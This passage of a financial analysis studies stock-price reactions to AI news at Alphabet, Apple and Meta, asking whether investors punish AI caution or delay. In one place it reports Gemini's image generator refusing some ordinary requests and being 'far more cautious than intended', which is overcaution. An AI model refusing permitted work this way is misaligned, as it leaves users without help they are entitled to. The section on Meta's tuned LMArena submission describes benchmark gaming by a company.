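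People who cite the Bard episode as proof that shareholders punish caution have to assume that Alphabet's shares fell because the company seemed behind in AI, while those who cite it as proof that shareholders punish recklessness have to assume that the shares fell because of the error in the demonstration. The price data do not show which explanation is right. Combining the two, so that fear of being behind caused the rush and the rush caused the error, does not help either side much, because slowing down would have prevented the embarrassment but left the fear in place.

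Even if haste explains the fall, the fall is weak evidence for the benefits of withholding a model for months. Google could have caught this error in less than a minute by typing the question into its own search engine, so avoiding it did not require a long delay.

Monday's price change is closer to a direct observation of how investors react to mild, visible restraint. Google announced Bard but withheld it from the public for further testing. Alphabet's shares trailed the Nasdaq by 0.8 percentage points, or about $11 billion. That difference is indistinguishable from zero, and it also includes investors' opinion of Bard itself. Still, nothing in Monday's trading suggests that the decision to test Bard before releasing it alarmed them.

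### The recovery

Alphabet's shares had not recovered by February 24, when the company was worth $1.14 trillion, according to the University of Maryland's *2023 Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks (Saturday, February 25)* (2023). That is about $89 a share, 17% below the close on February 7. The Nasdaq lost about 6% over the same period, so Alphabet trailed it by around 11 percentage points, more than its abnormal loss on the day of the fall.

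The shares recovered within ten weeks of the fall. The Iowa fund's report of April 17 gives a price of $108.87, about 1% above the class A close on February 7. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were both within about 1% of their February 7 levels in mid-April, so Alphabet had made up the loss relative to the market as well. This was a fairly high level to regain, since the shares on February 7 were at their highest since mid-September, according to InvestorPlace's *Why Is Google (GOOG, GOOGL) Stock Down 7% Today?*.

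Alphabet's shares had recovered by mid-April, so investors who held on lost nothing. The $100 billion fall in market value after Bard's telescope error did not last, but the recovery does not show that the sellers were wrong. With daily noise of 2%, a price change over those 46 or so trading days would have to exceed about 27% to stand out from ordinary variation. Unrelated good news could easily have hidden a permanent loss of 6.4%.

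Google also opened Bard to the public in March, and by April investors had less reason to worry that it was behind. Alphabet's price history cannot show whether its shares would have recovered as quickly if the company had responded to the fall by taking more time.

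## Alphabet's later falls, up to the record loss of October 2026

Alphabet had its worst day since its 2004 listing on October 29, 2026, when its class A shares lost 12.6%. In early 2023 investors thought Google was behind in AI, but by the end of 2025 many thought it was in front. This suggests that a perceived lag was not the main reason for Alphabet's large falls, because they should then have become smaller as Google caught up.

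The table lists the main price moves after the fall of February 2023.

| Date | News | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 22, 2024 | Google pauses Gemini's images of people | +1.1% | +2.1% | Nvidia's strong results lifted the whole market |
| Feb. 26, 2024 | Criticism of Gemini spreads | −4.4% | −0.4% | Ordinary noise |
| May 7, 2025 | Apple executive says searches in Safari fell | −7.3% | +0.4% | Threat to Google's contract with Apple |
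| Nov. 18 to 25, 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | +13.5% | +1.4% | Possible sale of Google's AI chips to Meta |
| Oct. 29, 2026 | Third-quarter results | −12.6% | −0.3% | Several pieces of bad news at once |

### The pause of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chatbot formerly called Bard. Users soon found that it drew German soldiers of 1943 and America's founders as people of various races, and that it refused some requests for pictures of white people. On Thursday, February 22, Google stopped it from making any images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search, wrote in a blog post the next day that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had also become far more cautious than intended.

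Google had publicly withdrawn a feature that it could have left running, so this is a case of visible restraint, although an embarrassing error prompted it. Shareholders gave no clear sign of objecting. With the beta of 1.15 used for February 2023, the market's rise that Thursday would have lifted Alphabet by about 2.4%, so the abnormal return was about −1.3%, well within the stock's normal daily variation.

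Alphabet lost about $80 billion in market value on Monday, two trading days after the pause. Over the weekend, critics had turned from the pictures to Gemini's written answers, and some questioned the competence of Google's managers. The abnormal return was −4.0%, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance for a share with 2% daily noise. From Wednesday's close to Monday's, Alphabet trailed the S&P 500 by about 5.3 percentage points, less than the 6.8 points needed for significance over three days.

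By March 18, the shares were above their pre-pause price, after Bloomberg reported that Apple was discussing using Gemini in iPhones. Google did not bring back images of people until late August, and at first only for some paying users. If investors were punishing Google for the withdrawal, they stopped about five months before it ended. But the feature earned Google almost nothing, and investors might react differently if a developer withdrew its main model.

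### Eddy Cue's testimony

On May 7, 2025, Eddy Cue, the head of Apple's services business, told a federal court in Washington that searches in Safari, the iPhone's browser, had fallen in April for the first time. He attributed this to people using AI. Alphabet's shares fell 7.3%, reducing its market value by more than $140 billion. The market rose slightly, so the abnormal return was about −7.8%. New US tariffs had made share prices unusually volatile that spring, but the fall would stand out even against normal daily variation of 3%.

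Investors were worried that people would ask a chatbot instead of searching, which could hurt Google no matter how good its own chatbot was. Weak models are an unlikely cause of the fall, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked first since March on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one.

Investors also worried that Google could lose its place in Safari, a concern that was only partly about AI. Google had paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the browser's default search engine, and Cue said Apple was looking at adding AI search services. He was a witness in the government's antitrust case against Google, and the judge had yet to decide whether to ban such payments. Apple wanted to keep the money, so Cue had a reason to stress how much competition Google already faced. Google replied the same day that its total searches were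 still growing, including those from Apple devices. His and Google's statements can both be true, because people also search through Google's own app.

Alphabet's shares were back at their old price within a week. By then, however, the S&P 500 had risen about 5%, mostly because the United States and China had agreed to lower their tariffs, and Alphabet still trailed it by about four points. In September the judge declined to impose the harshest penalty, a forced sale of Google's Chrome browser, partly because search now faced the competition from AI chatbots that had frightened investors in May. The shares rose 9% the next day.

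### The gains around Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and the model immediately ranked first on LMArena. Alphabet's shares barely moved that day but rose over the following week, including 6.3% on November 24, as users and analysts tried the model. From the day before the release to November 25, the shares gained 13.5%, 12 points more than the S&P 500. The gain added about $465 billion to Alphabet's market value. It was probably more than noise, since the threshold for a window of six trading days is a little under 10 points.

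Some of the gain came from other news. On the evening of November 24, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta might buy Google's AI chips. The next day, shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 2.6%. In his remarks to investors on the *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai called Gemini 3 "a major milestone" and reported that revenue from search had grown 17%.

This is the best evidence from Alphabet's history that being seen as behind in AI lowers a company's market value. If being seen as a leader adds another 10% or so to the company's value, a developer that gives up its lead might expect to lose a similar share. But the figure is very rough, because the reaction took a week and involved two businesses, models and chips.

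### October 29, 2026

Alphabet published its third-quarter results after the close of trading on Wednesday, October 28. The class A shares had closed at $324.89, and by about 6 p.m. in New York they were trading at $290.91, down 10.5%, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. There is little doubt that the results caused most of the fall, because it happened before any of Thursday's news.

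On Thursday the shares closed at $283.82, down 12.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates made during the day put the lost market value between $480 billion and $511 billion. Alphabet's profit and earnings per share imply about 12.3 billion shares, so the $41.07 drop in the share price erased roughly $500 billion. Only Nvidia had ever lost more market value in a day, according to Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026).

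Hardly any of this came from the wider market. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 0.3% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4%. With a beta of 1.15, the abnormal return is:

abnormal return = −12.64% − (1.15 × −0.3%) = −12.3%

This slightly understates the fall, because Alphabet itself dragged down the benchmark index. Four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day. If Alphabet made up about 6% of the index, the other companies gained about 0.5% on average, and Alphabet's abnormal return was closer to −13%. That is more than three standard deviations even for a share with 4% daily noise. The fall also passes the ranking test of Gelbach and colleagues, since it was the worst in more than 5,500 trading days.

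### What the results contained

Most of the figures in Alphabet's report were good. Revenue rose 25% to $127.58 billion and operating profit rose 30%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to businesses, doubled its revenue to $30.71 billion.

The worst-looking figure was earnings per share, which TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) gives as $2.12, against about $3.01 expected. Alphabet had recorded an $8.66 billion loss on shares it owns in other companies, after an enormous gain the quarter before that came partly from its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. The loss accounts for 55 to 70 cents of the shortfall, depending on tax, and a $1 billion charge for two European fines accounts for another 8 cents. That leaves perhaps 10 to 25 cents. According to 凤凰网, both revenue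 and adjusted earnings missed forecasts, so the results were disappointing, but by much less than the headline shortfall.

Reporters disagreed about the main cause. TechSpot blamed AI search in its headline, while Miller (2026) blamed AI spending in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*.

### Slower growth in search revenue

Revenue from "Search & other" rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, after growing 19% in the first (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). At 17% growth, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher.

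Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search engine, earns less than ordinary search and that this had contributed to the slowdown. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, and Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, both describe this as one reason among others.

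Alphabet's quarterly filing with US regulators contains better evidence. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that users clicked on Google's ads 8% more often than a year earlier, and that advertisers paid 4% more for each click. Multiplying the two reproduces the growth in revenue:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12

Over the first nine months of the year, clicks grew 11% and the price per click grew 4%. The price was therefore rising as fast as before, and the slowdown came from clicks, which must have grown by around 12 or 13% in the first half. Yet Pichai said that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. People were clicking on fewer ads per search. Google had faced a conflict between chatbots and advertising since ChatGPT appeared, and it was now visible in its accounts.

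The match is imperfect, partly because clicks in the filing include those in Gmail, Maps and the app store. Pichai gave no number for the growth in searches, and if Google counts each follow-up question in a conversation as a new search, some of that growth may come only from the way searches are counted. Growth in YouTube advertising also slowed, from 13% in the second quarter to about 9% in the third, and AI Mode can't have caused that. A weaker advertising market may have been part of the problem.

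Slower search growth could explain half or more of the $500 billion loss, based on the invented but reasonable growth rates used here. The missing $2.8 billion a quarter is only about $11 billion a year, so investors must have expected the slowdown to last. If search revenue grows 12% a year for three years instead of 17%, it ends up about 12% lower than it would have been. Search provides half of Alphabet's revenue, so total revenue would be about 6% lower. Profit would fall by more than that, because a search costs about as much to answer whether or not anyone clicks on an ad.

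People who study the business disagree about whether the slowdown will last. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told Marketplace that investors had overreacted, because Google has usually worked out how to make money from new kinds of search. Google is already putting ads into longer AI Mode conversations. Forrester argues in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) that all but one of the reasons Google gave for the slowdown are temporary.

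### The cost of competing

Alphabet also spent over $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, more than its operations brought in. Rijo found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in the filing, over seven times the quarter's revenue, for things like chips, servers and electricity.

The $51 billion in spending was probably not much of a surprise. It was about a quarter of Alphabet's forecast for 2026, which the company had raised in July to between $195 billion and $205 billion. The July results are a rough comparison because they combined higher spending with strong search revenue. The shares fell then too, with an abnormal return of −5.7% according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an investor data page. In October, when search revenue was weak, the abnormal return was more than twice as large.

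The difference cannot be attributed to search alone, because investors were more nervous by October and high interest rates had made it more expensive to borrow for data centers. The problems with search and AI spending also make each other worse, since advertising pays for much of the building. Shareholders are more likely to accept enormous spending when a company's main business is growing 17% a year than when it is growing 12%. Meta's shares have also fallen after announcements of higher AI spending.

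Interest rates cannot explain the fall on that day, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.05% to 4.94%, which normally helps shares. The fall also does not look like part of a general sell-off of AI shares, as most shares rose and some suppliers to chipmakers did well.

### Where Google's models stood

Google still appeared to be at or near the front in AI in October 2026. Gemini 3 had reached the top of LMArena eleven months earlier, and demand for Google's AI had grown quickly since. According to Xinhua, Pichai said that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. Cloud revenue had grown 82% in the second quarter and 103% in the third, and businesses would be unlikely to buy so much from a company whose AI they considered second-rate.

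McIntyre (2026) disagreed, writing in *Alphabet Is Most Beat Down AI Company* in late November that Gemini had been less advanced than ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, when Google agreed to supply it to Apple. Some investors surely shared this view, and a share price depends on what investors believe, regardless of test results. But nothing in the October results suggested that Google's models had become worse. The bad news was about how much Google earned from AI and spent on it.

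Alphabet's largest loss therefore came when it was at or near the front in AI. The fall was larger than that of February 2023 both as a percentage and in dollars, though the dollar difference partly reflects how much the company had grown. Shareholders were frightened partly by overspending to stay near the front, and partly because Google had built an AI product that people liked but that earned less than the one it replaced. This combination does not fit neatly into any of the usual kinds of bad AI news.

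Thursday's closing price of $283.82 was almost exactly the price on the day Google released Gemini 3, about eleven months earlier. The S&P 500 had risen by around 17% since then. Alphabet's shares had already fallen by a fifth from their high of $408.61 before the results came out, so investors had probably anticipated some of the trouble. Investors had not changed their minds by late November, when McIntyre judged that Alphabet had fallen further than the other large technology companies, although most AI shares had done badly.

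### Was it a delayed cost of being late?

A good counterargument is that the loss of October 2026 was a delayed result of Google's restraint. Google had a chatbot in 2021 but mostly withheld it from the public. Meanwhile, OpenAI got hundreds of millions of people used to asking ChatGPT instead of Google. Google then had to put conversational answers into its own search engine to keep its users, and had to spend enormous sums to catch up.

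Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that Google was cannibalizing its own product "because if they don't, somebody else will."

If the reply is right, Google's search business should have suffered soon after ChatGPT came out, but it did not. Search revenue was about $39.5 billion in the last full quarter before ChatGPT's release, and it was 60% higher four years later. Growth was still speeding up in early 2026, more than three years after Google had lost its chance to be first. The harm could take that long to appear, but it would then be almost impossible to distinguish from the effects of everything Google had done since.

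If Google had been losing users, the number of searches should also have fallen. Cue's testimony seemed to show such a drop, but by October 2026 Google reported that searches were growing unusually fast. The number of ad clicks per search had fallen, but that would have happened whichever company released the first popular chatbot. If Google had opened its chatbot to the public in 2021, it would have started taking business from its own search engine a year and a half earlier.

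Part of the reply still holds. Google's figures cover only its own searches, so they don't show how many questions now go to ChatGPT or Claude that would once have gone to Google. If Google had been first, it might have kept more of those users, and it could have introduced AI Mode slowly, once it knew how to sell ads in a conversation. But Shah's point is about competition, which would have reached Google sooner or later. OpenAI had been selling access to its language models since 2020 and would presumably have released a chatbot whatever Google did.

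Being late may therefore have contributed to the loss of October 2026, but it was probably not the main cause. The loss is also a poor guide for developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no profitable search engine for their own chatbots to undermine. Only the part of the loss tied to the cost of chips and data centers applies to them, and a developer that slows down spends less on these.

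## Apple's delayed Siri upgrade

Apple promised a much smarter version of Siri, its voice assistant, in June 2024 and released it in September 2026, about 17 months later than investors had first expected. It also spent far less on AI than Alphabet, whose spending worried investors. Apple is therefore a good test of how shareholders treat a large company that is slow in AI, though their reaction is harder to interpret because Apple had also broken a promise and the bad news came out as tariff fears were pulling down the whole market.

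### The promise of June 2024

Apple announced the upgrade on June 10, 2024, at its annual conference for software developers, as part of a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence. The new Siri would use personal information such as messages and emails, understand what was on the screen, and act inside apps. In Apple's demonstration, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up its status.

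Apple began advertising the new Siri in September 2024, when it launched the iPhone 16. Apple gave no exact release date in writing, saying only that the upgrade would arrive in the coming months, according to TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*. Analysts at the bank Citi came to expect it in April or May 2025.

Apple's shares fell 1.9% on the day of the announcement, then rose 7.3% the next day to a record close. Analysts argued that many owners of older iPhones would replace them because Apple Intelligence needed a recent model. The S&P 500 gained about 0.3% each day. With an assumed beta of 1.2, used for Apple throughout, the cumulative abnormal return over the two days was +4.6%, or about $140 billion. This is slightly below the usual 5.5% threshold for two days. Only part of the return could be due to Siri, since Apple had announced many other features, including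 a link to ChatGPT.

### The delay of March 2025

On Friday, March 7, 2025, Apple said the Siri features would take "longer than we thought" and that it now expected to release them "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). It gave no reason for the delay (Silicon UK, *Apple Confirms AI Improvements to Siri Delayed To 2026*).

The day Apple announced the delay, Bloomberg reported that engineers had been trying since mid-February to fix many bugs in the upgrade, and that executives including software chief Craig Federighi had found in their own testing that the features did not work properly. Bloomberg had already warned in February that the upgrade might be delayed, so the news was not a complete surprise.

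Apple's shares rose 1.6% that Friday, while the S&P 500 rose 0.6%. On Monday, Apple fell 4.8%, from $239.07 to $227.48. In its *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) against Apple, South Korea's National Pension Service attributes all of Monday's fall to the delay. Apple had about 15 billion shares, so the fall cut its market value by about $174 billion.

But that Monday was a terrible day for the whole market. President Trump had declined over the weekend to rule out a recession, and investors were already nervous about his tariffs. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 4.0%, its worst day since 2022. Apple's abnormal return was:

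abnormal return = −4.85% − (1.2 × −2.70%) = −1.6%

That is about $58 billion, a third of the raw loss, and well within the stock's normal daily variation. If some investors learned of the delay before Friday's close, the event window should also include Friday. The cumulative abnormal return over both days was only −0.7%.

The shares kept falling, however. Their abnormal return was −2.0% on Tuesday, −2.3% on Wednesday and −1.7% on Thursday, when they closed at $209.68. The cumulative abnormal return from Monday to Thursday was −7.6%, or about $270 billion. If Apple's daily noise is 2%, the loss is slightly below the four-day threshold for statistical significance, which is 7.8%. Apple's shares usually vary less than that, and with noise of 1.5% the loss would be well above the threshold. But anyone who picks a four-day window after seeing the shares fall for four days will tend to find a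 large effect.

Analysts reassessed iPhone sales that week in light of the delay. Citi cut its forecast for sales growth in 2025 from 5% to 2%, and on Wednesday Morgan Stanley lowered its target for Apple's share price from $275 to $252. In Morgan Stanley's survey, about half of the iPhone owners who had not bought an iPhone 16 said the slow arrival of Apple Intelligence had affected their decision, though people are not very reliable about why they didn't buy something. The analysts' cuts help explain why the shares fell for several days.

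Lost iPhone sales in 2025 are too small to explain the fall. Apple sold about $200 billion of iPhones a year, so Citi's three percentage points equal about $6 billion of revenue and perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion of profit. Some of those customers would have bought a new phone a year later. Even the $58 billion abnormal loss on Monday is about twenty times the lost profit. Either investors concluded that Apple would be weak in AI for years, or much of the fall had another cause.

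Tariffs are the obvious alternative explanation for the four-day loss. Apple assembled most of its iPhones in China, and on March 4 the United States had doubled its new tariff on Chinese goods to 20%. Adjusting for beta accounts for how Apple usually moves with the market, but not for the damage a trade war with China would do to Apple in particular. But the new tariffs that took effect that week were on steel and aluminum, which gave investors no particular reason to sell Apple on Tuesday through Thursday. The Siri delay probably explains some of the loss, though it is impossible to tell from the prices how much.

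By April 2 the shares had recovered to $223.89, 6.3% below their price before the delay, while the S&P 500 was down 1.7%. The remaining abnormal loss of about 4% is not statistically significant, because the threshold for significance over those 18 trading days is about 17%.

That evening Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, including an extra 34% on China and 46% on Vietnam, where Apple also has products made. Apple fell 9.2% the next day and the S&P 500 fell 4.8%. The pension fund blames Apple's fall on a Wall Street Journal column, published the same day, which complained that Apple had misled its customers. Investors had known about the delay for almost four weeks, so the column can hardly have cost Apple $310 billion. The abnormal return of −3.4% more likely reflects Apple's dependence on Asian factories. When Trump suspended most of the tariffs on April 9, the shares rose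 15% in a day.

The closest comparison is the 101 firms that missed a promised launch date, whose shares lost 5.25% on average. Apple's shares lost less than that on the first trading day after the announcement, but more over four days.

### Later news about Siri

Shareholders got several more pieces of news about Siri over the next 15 months. The table uses two-day windows where the hour of the news is uncertain.

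| Date | News | Apple | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar. 20–21, 2025 | Siri gets a new leader | +1.4% | −0.1% | +1.6% |
| June 9, 2025 | Developer conference without the new Siri | −1.2% | +0.1% | −1.3% |
| Dec. 1–2, 2025 | Apple's head of AI is to retire | +2.6% | −0.3% | +3.0% |
| Jan. 12, 2026 | Apple and Google announce the Gemini agreement | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| Feb. 11–12, 2026 | Report of further delays | −4.4% | −1.6% | −2.5% |
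| June 8, 2026 | Apple presents the new Siri | −1.9% | +0.2% | −2.1% |

None of these moves exceeds the usual threshold of about 4% for one day or 5.5% for two. But a test on a single event would usually miss a real loss of 2%.

In March 2025 Apple moved responsibility for Siri from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset. In December it announced that Giannandrea would retire. Apple's shares rose both times, perhaps because investors thought a change was overdue.

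At the June 2025 conference, Apple repeated that the new Siri needed more time to meet its quality standard. Apple's shares fell $2.47, according to BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors. By then, probably few people expected the upgrade to appear.

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement to base the models behind Siri on Google's Gemini models. Apple said Google's technology was the most capable of the options it had evaluated. The market's muted reaction in January shows little about what investors thought the agreement was worth, because Bloomberg had already reported in November that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year.

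A month later, a report said that some features planned for March would slip to May and others to September, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors*. Apple's shares fell 5% on February 12, their worst day since the tariff crisis of the previous April. Technology shares were falling generally, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had just accused Apple's news app of political bias. The further delay may still have been the main reason for the drop, since the news app brings in little of Apple's revenue and so shouldn't matter much to its value.

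The June 2026 announcement has the clearest timing. According to Bleeker (2026), in *Apple Finally Released A Brand-New Siri. Then Its Share Price Cratered*, the shares were up 2.5% early in the day, fell 4.8% after Apple presented the new Siri, and closed at $301.54, down 1.9%. The announcement very likely caused the reversal. Apple gave no firm release date and promised only a beta (test version) for 2026. The new Siri would not come to iPhones in the European Union, and it still needed regulatory approval in China.

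Bleeker thought most people would have to wait until 2027. But Apple released iOS 27, the iPhone software that contains the new Siri, to the public on September 14, 2026, as AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported. Investors had expected an autumn release since June, so the date was hardly a surprise.

### The shareholder suit

An investor sued Apple in a California federal court on June 20, 2025, alleging that the company had deceived shareholders into believing the new Siri would come to the iPhone 16, according to Law360's *Tucker v. Apple Inc. et al* (2025). The suit covers people who bought Apple shares between June 10, 2024 and June 9, 2025, the dates of two developer conferences, according to Robbins Geller's *Apple Inc. Class Action Lawsuit*. Reports at the time put the potential losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The shares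 fell 22% from their record close of $259.02 in December 2024 to the end of that period, losing about $860 billion in market value. Tariffs and other news caused much of that loss.

A related suit followed, and the court appointed National Pension Service as lead plaintiff. The fund's January 2026 complaint alleges that Apple barely had a working prototype when it announced the features. Apple had presented the features with video mock-ups of technology that did not exist, according to *Apple, Inc*, a page by the fund's lawyers, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. The complaint also accuses Apple of misleading investors about a court order on its App Store, a claim unrelated to AI.

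The fund attributes three share price falls to Siri alone, on March 10, March 12 to 13, and April 3, 2025. They add up to $43.45 a share, or about $650 billion, and nearly half of that comes from April 3, the day after the tariff announcement. Removing the market's movement cuts the total fall from 19% to about 9%, more than a third of which still comes from April 3. A fourth fall, of 6.4% in early May, followed both Apple's quarterly results and a ruling that Apple had willfully disobeyed the App Store order, so Siri's part in it can't be measured.

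MacRumors' *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance* (2026) reported that Apple has asked the judge to dismiss the case. Apple filed the request on February 25, 2026, and both sides have since finished their written arguments, according to the fund's lawyers.

The investors are suing Apple over a promise they say was misleading, not over the delay itself. US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors but does not require them to release products quickly. If Apple had said nothing in 2024 and launched the same Siri in September 2026, the investors would have had no promise to sue over. But Apple would also have missed the June 2024 rise in its share price and probably some iPhone sales.

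Customers separately sued Apple for false advertising over the same promise, and Apple agreed to pay $250 million (Tsai 2026, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*). That is less than 0.01% of its market value. A judge approved the settlement in July 2026, and eligible owners could get up to $95 per device (Miller 2026, *Apple Siri settlement*).

A developer that delays a model for safety reasons faces this kind of lawsuit mainly if it has already promised a release date, especially if it knew the date was unrealistic.

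### A discount for slowness, or a refuge

Over longer periods, investors have sometimes said that Apple's shares trailed those of other large technology companies because it was late in AI, and sometimes that Apple was a safe place to put money when they feared everyone else was spending too much on data centers. Each explanation fits only some periods. The table compares returns, excluding dividends, for Apple and the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies.

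| Period | Apple | Nasdaq 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 31, 2024 to June 30, 2025 | −18% | +8% | −26 |
| June 30 to Dec. 31, 2025 | +33% | +11% | +21 |
| Oct. 31 to Nov. 28, 2025 | +3% | −2% | +5 |
| Dec. 31, 2025 to mid-June 2026 | +10% | +19% | −9 |

The first half of 2025 is the best evidence that investors marked Apple down for being slow in AI. Apple lost nearly a fifth of its value while the index rose. But Trump also announced tariffs in that period, and in May he threatened a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad. The prospect of higher import costs could have lowered Apple's value even if the company had been excellent at AI.

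Apple's shares made up more than half of their gap with the index in the second half of 2025, although the Siri upgrade was still delayed. Over the full year they trailed the index by about 11 percentage points. The shares gained 13% in one week of August, when Apple promised another $100 billion of investment in the United States and Trump said that companies building there would be exempt from a planned tariff on computer chips. They rose 3.8% on September 3, after a judge allowed Google to keep paying Apple for its place in the Safari browser. The iPhone 17 then sold well without the new Siri, which casts doubt on the idea that the delay had ruined demand.

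The case for Apple as a refuge rests on its low capital spending. It spent about $13 billion in its 2025 financial year, one-fourth of what Alphabet spent in the third quarter of 2026. Apple has less to lose if AI is less profitable than expected, and it can rent a model from Google for about $1 billion a year if AI does well.

November 2025 is a fair test of whether investors treated Apple as a refuge, because they were then openly worried about an AI bubble. Apple gained 3% that month, while Microsoft lost 5% and Nvidia nearly 13%. This is consistent with Apple being a refuge, but its five-point lead over the index is well within normal monthly variation. Alphabet, one of the heaviest spenders, gained 14%, helped by the release of Gemini 3. Investors were evidently still willing to back a company that spent heavily if they liked the results.

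By mid-June 2026 Apple was behind again. Its shares had just had their worst week since February, and they were expensive for a company whose AI-driven wave of iPhone sales kept being postponed, according to Stan (2026) in *Apple investors losing patience with AI delays after WWDC*. Over the full year between Apple's conferences, however, the shares outperformed the Nasdaq 100. They rose by about 50% from the June 2025 conference, when Apple had no new Siri to show, to the June 2026 conference, when it presented one, while the index rose by about 35%.

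Apple's shares might have risen even more without the Siri delay. But good iPhone sales and relief over tariffs outweighed any discount for Apple's slowness in AI.

### How much of the delay was restraint

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told analysts in May 2025 that the company had delayed the features because they needed more work to meet its "high-quality bar". At an internal meeting in March, Robby Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, had told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. He added that competitors might have launched them in that state, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *14th March 2025* (Willison, 2025).

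On this account, Apple showed a limited kind of visible restraint by holding back something it could have released. An assistant that acts inside apps can send the wrong message or delete the wrong file, so a failure rate of 20% or more is a good reason to wait. Google faced the same decision with Bard in early 2023 and released it as an experiment. Apple later did something similar when it launched the new Siri as a beta.

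Apple's privacy policy also slowed its AI work. Apple runs many AI features on the phone and sends harder requests to servers designed so that even Apple can't read the requests. A model small enough for a phone is weaker than one in a data center. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that some people at Apple thought a reliable Siri would need more powerful models than its devices could comfortably run. Investors had known about the privacy policy for years, so the price moves of 2025 can't show how much it hurt Apple.

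Most of the delay, though, was because Apple could not build a reliable upgrade. Federighi said in interviews in June 2025 that Apple had a working first version but could not make it reliable enough, so engineers had to move to a new design. The pension fund, citing former employees, alleges that there was no functional model at all. Even if Federighi is right, Apple did not have a finished product. It needed 18 more months and a model bought from a rival to build one, which a company delaying only out of caution would not usually need.

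Apple's stock losses therefore mostly reflect a broken promise and doubts about its engineers, along with the effect of tariffs. A company that investors believed capable and that had promised no date would presumably lose less from the same delay. But Apple earns its money from phones, which people kept buying while they waited for the Siri upgrade. A company that sells only AI models could lose a much larger share of its value from a delay, because its customers can switch as soon as a rival's model is better.

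## Meta's reorganization after Llama 4

Like Apple, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was slow in AI, but it responded differently. After releasing a disappointing model, Llama 4, in April 2025, it rebuilt its AI group at great expense and roughly doubled its capital spending within a year. Nearly all its revenue came from advertising, which kept growing fast while its models lagged. We can therefore compare how investors react to a late model with how they react to the cost of catching up.

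### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Many developers had built products on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and run. Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday, April 5, 2025. In Meta's tests, the larger one, Maverick, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta also previewed a much bigger model, Behemoth. An early version beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several tests but trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

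Maverick also took second place on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which developers could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025) and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons users had voted on. In these, the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). When LMArena ranked the public version, it placed around 32nd, below several models that had been out for months, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

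Researchers later found that Meta had privately tested as many as 27 models on LMArena in the month before Llama 4's release, according to an article shared by Nexa, an internet research center in Turin. A developer that tests many versions and submits only the best one tends to get an inflated score, because the best version's lead is partly luck. LMArena called this description misleading and said it published scores only for models that developers release publicly.

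Some critics alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the answers to the tests. A Meta executive called this "simply not true" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. Developers who used the public models were disappointed anyway, partly because the models struggled with long texts.

Meta's share price can't be used to judge how investors reacted to any of this, because the whole market was volatile at the time. In the two trading days before the release, the S&P 500 had lost more than 10% because of President Trump's tariffs. On Monday, as a false report spread that he would suspend the tariffs, the index swung between a loss of 4.7% and a gain of 3.4%. It closed down 0.2%. Meta rose 2.3% that day and fell 1.1% on Tuesday, when the index fell 1.6%.

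Meta's cumulative abnormal return over the two days was +3.3%, assuming a beta of 1.2, which is used for Meta throughout. This is weak evidence that investors liked Llama 4, because moves of this size were happening daily without any news about Meta's models. Its abnormal return was −3.2% on the Thursday before the release and +2.1% on the Friday.

### The delay of Behemoth

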